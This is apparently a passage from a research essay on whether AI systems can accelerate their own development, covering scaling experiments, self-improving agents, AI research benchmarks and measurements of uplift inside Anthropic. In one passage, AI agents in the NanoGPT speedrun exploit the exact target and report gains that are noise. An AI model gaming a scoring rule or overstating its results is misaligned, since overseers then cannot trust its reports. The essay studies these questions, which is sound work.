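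Gundlach and colleagues trained a small transformer repeatedly, each time replacing a modern component with an older one, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together implied that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the main type of language network before transformers, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. Including published estimates for better data, tokenizers and networks that use only some of their parameters at a time brought the total gain to about 76 times.

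They then trained both types of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. Each network's reducible loss followed a power law in compute.

| Network | Exponent | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | about 31,000 times |
| Transformer with older components | 0.089 | about 2,400 times |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | about 1,700 times |

The newer components hardly changed the exponent, but the transformer itself raised it considerably. That measured increase is an exception to Ord's view that better methods leave the exponent unchanged.

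To match an LSTM trained with compute $C$, a transformer needs compute proportional to $C^{0.067/0.093}$, or $C^{0.72}$. The saving therefore grows as $C^{0.28}$ and nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in $C$. It rose from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the target loss fell, and would be about 77-fold at 2017 compute budgets.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold since the LSTM at 2023 budgets. The switch to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, the corrected balance between parameters and data for 3.7, and all other changes for 2.6. In logarithmic terms, the first two changes, whose benefits depend on scale, account for 88 percent of the gain.

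The total is very uncertain because it extrapolates from experiments that used at most roughly $10^{17}$ operations to the 2023 budget of about $10^{22}$. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter puts the total anywhere from 485 to about 36,000, even if the curves still match the experiments at $10^{16}$ operations. Better tuning might also have improved the LSTM. But when Gundlach and colleagues varied these assumptions, the switch to transformers and the corrected balance still accounted for most of the measured gain.

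Progress that depends on scale can also look faster than it is. If a series of transformers all use the same efficient design but each is trained with more compute than the last, their advantage over LSTMs grows by 63 percent a year. The same series shows no progress relative to ordinary transformers, because the design saves a constant factor of two. Historical estimates of $r$ may therefore count gains from using an old invention in larger training runs as research progress.

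Gundlach later checked the rate of progress at a fixed scale using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition that AI agents have also tried. Contestants train a model the size of a small GPT-2 to a set loss as fast as they can on eight chips. The competition's records, combined with the cost of training GPT-2, suggest that efficiency grew about 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2026, close to the 1.58-fold that the LSTM and transformer experiments implied for runs of about $10^{18}$ operations. However, some of the winning tricks may work only for this model, and for 2019 to 2023 the competition suggests a 6.8-fold gain while the experiments suggest 2.9-fold.

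Cunningham and colleagues' calculation gives an $r$ of 0.43 instead of 1 if growth is 1.6-fold a year, which changes forecasts a great deal. In Tadepalli's simulations, 85 percent of the runs in the fifth with the fastest efficiency growth produced a self-sustaining acceleration, compared with none in the fifth with the slowest.

### If training compute stops growing

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme form of this dependence with the formula

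$$\text{ability} = \min(A, T) \times T$$

where $T$ is training compute and $\min(A,T)$ is whichever of $A$ and $T$ is smaller. Better methods help only as long as there is enough compute to use them. In the standard model, ability is simply $A \times T$.

| Training compute, $T$ | Efficiency, $A$ | Ability, $A \times T$ | Ability, $\min(A,T) \times T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
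| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

With compute fixed at 100, ability in the last column cannot exceed $T^2$, or 10,000. AI researchers could make $A$ ten times larger without improving the next model. If compute also rises tenfold, ability rises a hundredfold because the better methods become useful.

The two formulas agree as long as $A$ is no larger than $T$. If compute has always grown fast enough to keep up with new methods, past growth in ability can't show which formula is right. The second formula is deliberately extreme, since methods did improve somewhat at fixed scale in the experiments.

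Cunningham and colleagues also reply that researchers may have found methods suited to large training runs because they expected runs to get larger. With a fixed stock of chips, people or AI systems would look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this *directed technical change*. It makes self-improvement on fixed compute possible, but there is little evidence about how many such methods exist, because the companies with the most resources have had little need for them.

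Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that algorithms' dependence on scale could make an acceleration more or less likely. Slower past progress at fixed compute suggests slower future progress. But each new level of compute may make new methods worth finding, so many could remain undiscovered even if researchers stop at today's level. On this view, the record from smaller training runs is poor evidence for or against an acceleration.

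Better methods might also depend on scale more than Gundlach and colleagues estimate. They assigned a constant twofold advantage to networks that use only some of their parameters at a time, but two other studies found advantages of 7-fold and 20-fold that grew with compute. Reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, because a model has to solve a problem sometimes before training can reinforce the solution.

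A company that relies on small experiments could also discard the next equivalent of the transformer, because a method whose advantage grows with scale may look unremarkable in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute would make such methods harder to discover as well as harder to use.

### How much of the progress is better data?

Better methods might also need better data, which a company can't always get through more thought alone. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress came from improving the text and problems on which models train. Forecasters often count any progress that compute doesn't explain as algorithmic, and that includes gains from better data. Millidge names a few real algorithmic improvements, including reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers,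 but notes that even reinforcement learning depends on having good problems.

A result from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues seems to point the other way. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it showed that most algorithmic progress was "data-augmenting", meaning that it had the same effect as more data. If a new method lets a model learn as much from one token as it used to learn from two, the model needs half as much text, and the supply is less likely to run out. However, replacing poor tokens with better ones could have the same effect in the statistics, so the result doesn't show whether models learned more from the same text or trained on better text.

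Experiments can separate the effect of better data from that of better training recipes. In Patel and Han's comparison, better data was worth more than three times as much compute as better recipes at the largest budget. Their oldest dataset contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. For the newest, developers searched far more of the web and trained a classifier to pick out text likely to improve a model.

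Data plays a smaller role in other comparisons. Gundlach and colleagues estimate its contribution at threefold or less, because most older web datasets differed by no more than that in a large comparison. In the later work on NanoGPT, Gundlach estimates that including data would raise the total gain since 2019 about tenfold, but attributes much of this to using data better. GPT-2's developers probably trained on the same text many times, and newer developers get better results by training once on a larger collection. Gundlach suspects that better text accounts for a factor of only two to four when the amount of data is held fixed.

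The answer also depends on the test. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues measured loss on standard texts, where carefully chosen data may help little. Data close to the subject of a test can raise the score much more, and Gundlach finds Millidge's claim more convincing for specialised benchmarks. The claim is probably too strong for loss, but the contribution of better data to the abilities that matter for AI research remains an open question.

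AI systems can filter text and write new problems, so these improvements in data could continue as part of AI self-improvement. But filtering may be close to a one-time gain. Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms cite a study in which filtering helped small training runs but became counterproductive with enough compute. Cunningham and colleagues see more room for growth in the problems and simulated workplaces that companies use for reinforcement learning, which AI could help design.

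Some data has to come from outside the company. A model may need records of how people do a particular job, or the results of decisions that take months to have an effect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of such records for every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but probably wouldn't stop it from accelerating. Data is easier to get for AI research because much of the work already takes place on computers and experiments produce new data, although each experiment also uses compute.

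## Experiments in which AI systems improve AI systems

Small experiments can show how much a better AI system would help find the next one, which records of human research can't. These experiments are possible because AI systems already train on their own answers, rewrite their own tools and speed up the code that trains other models. Most of the experiments measure the size of one gain, but estimating Yudkowsky's $k$ also requires knowing how much that gain helped produce the next.

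### Models trained on their own answers

In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022), Huang, Gu and colleagues at Google had a language model write 32 solutions to each practice problem, then trained it on the solutions that reached the most common answer, without checking whether that answer was correct. The model's score on a test of school-level math word problems rose from 74.4 to 82.1 percent.

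Later rounds of self-training tend to add less. In *Beyond Human Data* (2023), Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues trained a model on its own solutions over several rounds, keeping only solutions that passed an automatic check. On new mathematics problems, rounds after the first brought only small improvements. On new programming problems, the second round made the model worse, even though its score on the training problems kept rising.

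An invented example shows why the gains shrink. Say a model has 1,000 practice problems, of which it solves 400 reliably, 300 occasionally and 300 never. Training on its occasional successes makes it reliable on the 300 it solves occasionally. The better model then occasionally solves 100 of the problems it never solved before, so the next round adds 100, and the round after that adds about 33. Each gain is one third of the previous one ($k = 1/3$), so the total levels off at about 850 problems. New problems of the right difficulty could sustain the gains, but progress would then depend on the supply of such problems.

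### Agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent consists of a language model and a program that gives it instructions and tools. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built one that improves the program while the model stays the same. The name refers to a hypothetical machine that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead. It keeps an archive of agents, which starts with a single simple one, and repeats four steps:

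1. It picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The agent writes the feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs in open-source software, compared with 20 percent for the original agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. For example, the agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

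To test whether earlier gains helped with later ones, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent wrote every modification. That version's gains soon tapered off, while the full system kept improving. This is some of the most direct evidence that self-improvement can build on itself. It doesn't show that $k$ is above one, because a system with a $k$ of 0.5 would also beat one that couldn't reuse its gains.

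The improvements also carried over to other models. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved agent solved 59.5 percent. Switching to the newer model did not raise the original agent's score, but it added almost ten percentage points to the improved agent's. Better tools can therefore raise the return on a better model, and an estimate based on either alone would leave out this effect.

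The agents in this experiment couldn't change their model or the rule for choosing which agent to modify next. A run took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues don't know whether a longer one would have kept improving. They assume that an agent with a higher coding score is better at improving itself, which is plausible because self-modification is a coding task. But an agent could get better at fixing bugs without getting better at choosing what to change about itself.

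A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, addresses this last problem. Its search relies on a measure of how productive all of an agent's descendants are, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). This measure is closer to $k$ than the agent's own score is.

### AlphaEvolve's one percent

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system, which runs on Google's Gemini models, found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training them. This made the routine 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent, according to the paper.

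Those two figures differ because the routine accounts for only a small part of training time, which limits what speeding it up can save. A routine that runs 23 percent faster takes about 19 percent less time. If this saved 1 percent of training time, the routine must have taken up about 5 percent, which is the most that any speedup of it could have saved. A 1 percent saving equals about three days of progress if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume.

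AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources. These savings are worth a lot of money to Google, but they are one-off gains. For this loop to sustain itself, a Gemini model that was 1 percent more efficient to train would have to help AlphaEvolve find at least another 1 percent saving, and the first saving alone doesn't show whether it did.

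According to Google DeepMind (2026), the payments company Klarna had used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models by May 2026. Klarna's gain may have been so much larger than Gemini's because engineers had spent less time optimizing Klarna's code.

### What people achieved in the NanoGPT speedrun

The effect of the starting point is easier to study where human effort is documented, as in the NanoGPT speedrun, a race to train a small model to a target loss. METR examined the first 77 records, which 36 people set between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

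METR sorted the records by how deep the ideas were and where they came from. Simple and moderately difficult changes together made training about 21 times faster, while deeper ideas contributed a further factor of only about 1.5. Techniques taken directly from elsewhere contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted techniques 3.0 and new inventions 1.6. But inventions became more common as fewer known techniques were left to try. Only one of the first 20 records came from an original idea, compared with a third of the later ones. That idea was Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, which developers have since used in much larger models.

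Four of the records credit an AI system alongside a person. One of these systems found that the code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. None of the four contributions was deep, but many recent human contributions weren't either. METR doesn't know how much people guided the systems or how many attempts failed.

In a later study, METR estimated how much human labor this progress takes. Two leading contributors said they had spent about 142 hours on six records that together brought a 9.8 percent speedup, or about 14 hours for each percent. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record from the code and discussions. The model's estimates were lower than the contributors' own, so METR corrected for the difference and settled on 16 hours, or about $2,500, for each further 1 percent speedup.

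This cost barely changed while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In the Jones equation, a constant cost for each percentage gain means that $\beta$ is about zero, so ideas weren't getting harder to find. The contributors said that good ideas were becoming scarcer, but that improvements in their own tools and intuitions offset this.

METR doubts that the cost would stay constant over a wider range, and the earlier records support that doubt. Up to about the nineteenth record, each percent cost only about $200, mostly because contestants could copy what others had already discovered. The cost estimate for later records may be too low, since it leaves out the research behind published ideas and much of the time people spent thinking and talking about the competition.

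### How far an agent's budget goes

METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve the seventy-eighth record of about 86 seconds. Each agent worked for up to five days and could run experiments on 32 chips. METR compared the results with human work using an *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

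| Model | Speedup after rechecking | Expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | none | $0 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | $2,300 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | $3,300 |

The two other models also had horizons above zero. The rechecking mattered because training times vary from run to run, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had reported improvements that turned out to be noise.

The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted only about half of GPT-5.5's speedup and 60 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's. Some changes worked only because they exploited the exact target, for example by stopping training the moment the loss first touched it. Many others adjusted settings in ways unlikely to help with other models. But GPT-5.5 also rewrote the program's data loading, which the maintainer considered good engineering.

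The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. If a 1 percent gain costs people $10,000, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 rises to $14,400, and if it costs them $1,000, the horizon drops to $120. The agents spent 70 to 90 percent of their money on experiments, which METR attributes partly to how it set up the runs. METR doubts that a cheaper setup would raise the largest speedup the agents could reach.

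By comparison, the two contestants METR interviewed had each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on chip time across all their records, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." This is evidence against a severe compute bottleneck, at least for a model small enough to train in two minutes.

### The apple-picking model

If an agent can do $3,300 worth of human work for the same money, why not run it ten times and get $33,000 worth? Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare research to picking apples from a tree. People can reach every apple, while an agent picks faster but can reach only the low ones. The share of apples still on the tree is

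$$\lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)e^{-r_H x_H}$$

Here $\lambda$ (not the $\lambda$ in the Jones equation) is the share of apples within the agent's reach, $x_H$ and $x_A$ are the amounts spent on people and agents, and $r_H$ and $r_A$ are how fast each finds apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones.

Suppose the agent can reach 40 percent of the apples and finds them ten times as fast as people do for the same money. With $r_A = 1$ and $r_H = 0.1$ per $1,000, the model gives these results.

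| Amount spent | Apples left by the agent alone | Apples left by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 75% | 90% |
| $3,000 | 62% | 74% |
| $5,000 | 60% | 61% |
| $10,000 | 60% | 37% |
| $20,000 | 60% | 14% |

The agent is far ahead at first, but people overtake it at just over $5,000 of spending, its expenditure horizon. A second run of the same agent would find hardly anything. The best plan is to spend about $1,800 on the agent and the rest on people. That $1,800 achieves as much as about $4,100 of human work, but the agent doesn't help people find the remaining apples any faster.

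Progress therefore jumps with each new generation of agents, then returns to its old pace until a more capable generation arrives. This differs from the Jones model, which describes progress with a single number and doesn't distinguish the easy remaining ideas from the hard ones. In practice, frequent releases would blur the jumps together.

In an experiment by Andrej Karpathy, an agent spent two days trying about 700 changes to a small training program that Karpathy had already tuned by hand. It found about 20 changes that worked together, which cut the time needed to reach GPT-2's level by about 11 percent. Karpathy said the improvements were real and that he had missed them, but he did not call them groundbreaking research.

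Agents can improve themselves in this model if the apples they pick make the next generation taller. When agents become slightly taller, they reach some new apples, and those apples add some further height. Progress sustains itself if

$$f(\lambda) \times \beta > 1$$

where $f(\lambda)$ is how many new apples come within reach for each unit of height and $\beta$ is how much height each apple adds. The product is another version of $k$. It can be above one where the tree is full of apples and fall below one higher up, so a burst of progress at one level says little about the next. Cunningham and Shetty present this as a proof of concept and don't estimate either number for AI research.

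They expect easy improvements to be more common where ideas are quick to test, such as in finding better instructions and tools for an existing model. The Darwin Gödel Machine found improvements of this kind. The first stage of training probably has fewer easy improvements.

### A 52-fold speedup and a test of judgement

Anthropic gives every new model the same task, which is to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Anthropic reports an average speedup of about 3-fold for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52-fold for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speedup.

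In the speedrun, Claude Opus 4.8 gained only about 1.5 percent. The difference comes largely from the starting code, because people had already spent two years improving the speedrun record. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on how much room the starting code leaves for improvement and doesn't translate into faster training of real models. Comparing models is more informative, since they all start from the same code. The comparison shows rapid progress at finding easy improvements, but not how many remain in code that experts have already optimized.

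Anthropic also tested models' research judgement. It found 129 moments in its researchers' sessions with Claude when the researcher took an unproductive direction. Various models saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the suggestion was better than what the researcher did. Claude Opus 4.5's suggestions were judged better 51 percent of the time in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview's were judged better 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

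The choice of moments favours the models, because Anthropic picked ones in which the researcher had gone wrong. In 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step had been strong, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20 percent of the time. The models were getting better at catching mistakes but were still far from matching good human decisions.

Anthropic also let a group of Claude agents run a research project on whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. The aim was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000, and designed all the experiments themselves. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring rule, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale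 models.

### Choosing experiments in TasteVal

A score on such projects reflects both the ability to choose good experiments and the ability to code them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides the work between two AI agents to measure the choice of experiments alone. The agent being tested plans each experiment and interprets the result, while a second agent, the same in every test, writes and runs the code.

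The test has eight unpublished problems in AI research, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours of computing on one chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, to work under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt as the standard. If a model needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score that took the best expert 40, its *compute multiplier* is 2.

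Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

Whether this is a sharp acceleration depends on the measure. The models' final scores, ignoring how much computing they used, doubled every 14.6 months, with no significant change in pace. Both results are possible if scores rise slowly late in an attempt, because a slightly better researcher then needs much less computing to reach the same score. For instance, if scores grew as the fifth root of computing time, a researcher whose scores were 15 percent higher would need half the time to match a rival.

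Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions. Most followed known recipes or combined known methods, and none contained an invented component. The experts didn't invent anything either, so the result may reflect the kind of problem more than a weakness of AI. The transcripts show that the best experts worked more carefully than Claude Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment. These experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that.

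TasteVal also offers some evidence on whether thinking can replace experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think much longer between experiments, its multiplier rose by an estimated 38 percent, but the confidence interval runs from a 14 percent loss to a 118 percent gain. Total cost rose by 53 percent. The agent began to predict results and to set conditions for abandoning an experiment.

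For AI progress to sustain itself in the model by Cunningham and colleagues, research effort would have to rise by about 17 percent for each point that AI gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimated a rise of about 9 percent, without counting better choice of experiments. In TasteVal, better choices have recently made experiments about 16 percent more productive for each point gained. Adding this effect could push the total over the threshold if AI ran the whole laboratory. If people still took a third of the research budget, the result would depend much more on uncertain assumptions, and progress would not sustain itself if experiments took a large share of the budget.

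Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that gains on small problems with quick, reliable scores carry over to research on the largest models, and that models are getting better at choosing which problems to work on, which TasteVal doesn't test. Models still trail people on a related skill. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent agreement among the researchers themselves.

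### Lambert's objection

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks that results like these provide little evidence about runaway progress. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that AI is already central to AI development but expects progress to look more linear than exponential, because friction reduces the gains from each round of self-improvement.

Lambert mainly argues that agents do well at improving a single number, such as a model's loss, while building a leading model requires improving many things at once without making any of them worse. A model with a lower loss may not be more useful to people, and a more useful model may not be better at designing experiments. Lambert compares the current excitement to that over AutoML, software that searches for better network designs and settings but never changed the daily work of AI researchers.

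Lambert also expects little gain from running ever more agents at once. A researcher who directs three or four agents gets a lot more done, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day, and Lambert expects AI managers to have the same problem. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. This view agrees with the apple-picking model, in which a second run of the same agent finds little, and with Trammell's argument that there is a limit to how many researchers can work usefully at once.

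Anthropic answers a similar objection by arguing that AI rarely advances through sudden insights. Most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Even if AI never learned to choose good research directions, people could spend their time on that and each direct far more work. This is a good argument for faster progress but a weaker one for self-sustaining acceleration, because human judgement would then become the slow step. Anthropic has already found that people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

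One reader of Lambert's essay replies that models can generate almost unlimited training problems in mathematics, then apply what they learn to programming and physics. This is plausible for mathematics, where answers can be checked automatically. But the reader doesn't answer Lambert's question of whether skill at checkable problems carries over to building better models.

TasteVal partly tests the claim about single numbers. In four of its problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule, so models had to work out for themselves how to measure progress. This roughly halved the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0, from 1.12 to 0.54, which supports Lambert's view that a clear target makes research much easier for AI. But the multiplier of the older Claude Opus 4.5 fell by a similar proportion, from 0.14 to 0.057, so the newer model was eight times as efficient as the older one with a visible score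 and more than nine times as efficient without it. With only four problems these figures are imprecise, but they give no sign that the models had improved only at optimising a score they were given.

A fuller test would repeat the comparison from the Darwin Gödel Machine but let the agents improve the underlying model too. Each generation of agents in one group would train the next, while the original agents would train every generation in a control group with the same computing budget. If the first group's lead kept growing on tasks that neither group had trained for, Lambert's objection would be much weaker. Zhang and colleagues leave this kind of self-training to future work because it takes so much compute.

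## Why the return is hard to measure inside AI companies

Only AI companies could run such a comparison at full scale, and none has published one. The usual explanation, that self-improving systems don't exist yet, holds only for a fully autonomous loop, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor without people. A partial loop is already running. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025, and Anthropic uses some of that code to build the next Claude.

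The partial loop has a return, even if it is small. Estimating it requires measuring how much more a slightly better AI system adds to research. That is hard because ability has no agreed unit, and companies add chips and staff while their models improve. Also, few generations of models have contributed much to research so far, and companies keep most of the relevant data private.

### Code and tasks

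The most quoted indicator is the amount of code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In an October securities filing, the company put the third-quarter figure at more than 45 times the 2024 level and said Claude wrote over 90 percent of the code in September. If the two figures measure the same thing, code output per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter, but nobody has suggested that Anthropic's research became five times as productive in that time.

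Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. People also take on different jobs when code takes less effort to write. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, but Anthropic would probably never have given an engineer that much time for it.

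Thomas Kwa of METR tried to infer researchers' productivity from the eightfold rise in code output, which led to a discussion of how code combines with other work. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding, and each idea needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. If coding became instantaneous, they could handle at most twice as many ideas and so produce at most twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore means they now use more code for each unit of other work. One commenter suggested that teams test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

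If code and other work can partly replace each other, the gain could be larger. With equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of one, output grows with the square root of the amount of code, so eight times the code gives 2.8 times the output, and 45 times the code gives 6.7 times the output. Counting code can't show which formula is right.

Anthropic has also estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. This is a more relevant measure than lines of code, but Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and the share doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. If the 26 percent took no time and the rest took as long as before, research and development would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true speedup could be higher because Claude also helps with work that people lead,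 or lower if the tasks Claude leads matter less than the others.

### Asking the staff

Companies also ask employees about *uplift*, the factor by which AI raises their output. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. That condition usefully excludes jobs like the 800 fixes. Anthropic thinks the true uplift was somewhat lower.

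An earlier Anthropic survey about Claude Opus 4.5 found a median of 2 times and a mean above 3 times among heavy users, according to figures quoted by the LessWrong user wunan. A few very high answers can raise a mean that much. METR's survey of technical workers in early 2026 found 1.4 to 2 times.

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. A 2025 METR study found that AI made experienced open-source programmers less productive, and a comment in wunan's discussion cites it as evidence that people overestimate the benefit. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but no comparable trial from inside a leading company has been published.

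Asking researchers how much AI speeds up their work can be ambiguous. Suppose a researcher used to spend 20 hours a week coding and 20 on other work, and AI now makes the coding ten times as fast. The same work takes 22 hours, so the overall speedup is about 1.8 times, but a researcher thinking mainly of the coding might answer 10.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and their framing could have affected the answers. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asks Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long people spent on it. It also asks for senior staff's considered estimate of a precisely defined quantity, such as how much faster an employee would have to work to have the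 same effect as AI.

### A look inside Anthropic

The most thorough outside attempt at measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They measured progress with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and has risen by about 29 points a year since. The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

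That interval depends on the index measuring ability correctly. Suppose a model's score on a test rises from 50 to 90 percent. Under the index's formula, this is a gain of 2.2 units if scores on that test rise with ability at the standard rate, but only 1.1 if they rise twice as steeply. When METR analysed the benchmarks in other reasonable ways, including with different estimates of question difficulty, the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

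METR also got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Better models make this problem worse. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. METR could establish only that Mythos Preview can do tasks of at least 16 hours, because METR's existing tasks hardly go beyond that length.

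A short record also makes it hard to tell a faster trend from a single jump. If ability normally rises by 15 points a year and one unusually good model adds 10 more, first-year progress looks 1.7 times as fast as before. If the old pace otherwise continues, the average over three years is only 1.2 times the old rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the public models alone are consistent with a jump at Mythos Preview and no change in the underlying pace. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out, but other outsiders have no access to those models.

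Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers can't check the reasoning behind those conclusions.

Readers of a company's public report can miss estimates that appear only in the private version. In August 2026, Anthropic said in a public report that AI had made its progress significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the overall figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

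The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold that is crossed if the pace doubles and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

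A doubling in pace measures the return on AI research only if AI caused the doubling. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration and that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, but 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that the public version omits the specific evidence for this.

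A new method found mainly by people can also speed up progress. In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of ability and compared how well each predicted later results. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. The first reasoning models appeared in 2024, before AI did much of the research, so this acceleration is poor evidence of a feedback loop.

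If AI caused the recent doubling, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates the size of this increase.

- Progress depends on both better methods and more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. To raise the total from two units to four without extra growth in training compute, methods must contribute three units, so they have to improve three times as fast.
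- Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments stays on its old path, improving methods three times as fast takes $3^2$, or nine, times the labour.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace.

Cotra allows for methods improving two to three times as fast, which gives an initial uplift of 4 to 9. She settles on an uplift of about 10 for today, and Anthropic's staff now informally report about 12. A tenfold uplift means each researcher thinks and works ten times as fast, which is worth more than a team ten times as large.

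The second step depends on how fast compute for experiments has grown. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company has a strong incentive to buy more of this compute when its researchers become more productive. If Anthropic had tripled both effective research labor and experiment compute relative to their earlier trends, methods would improve three times as fast with an uplift of only three. A modest uplift and a lot of extra compute could therefore produce the same doubling as a tenfold uplift.

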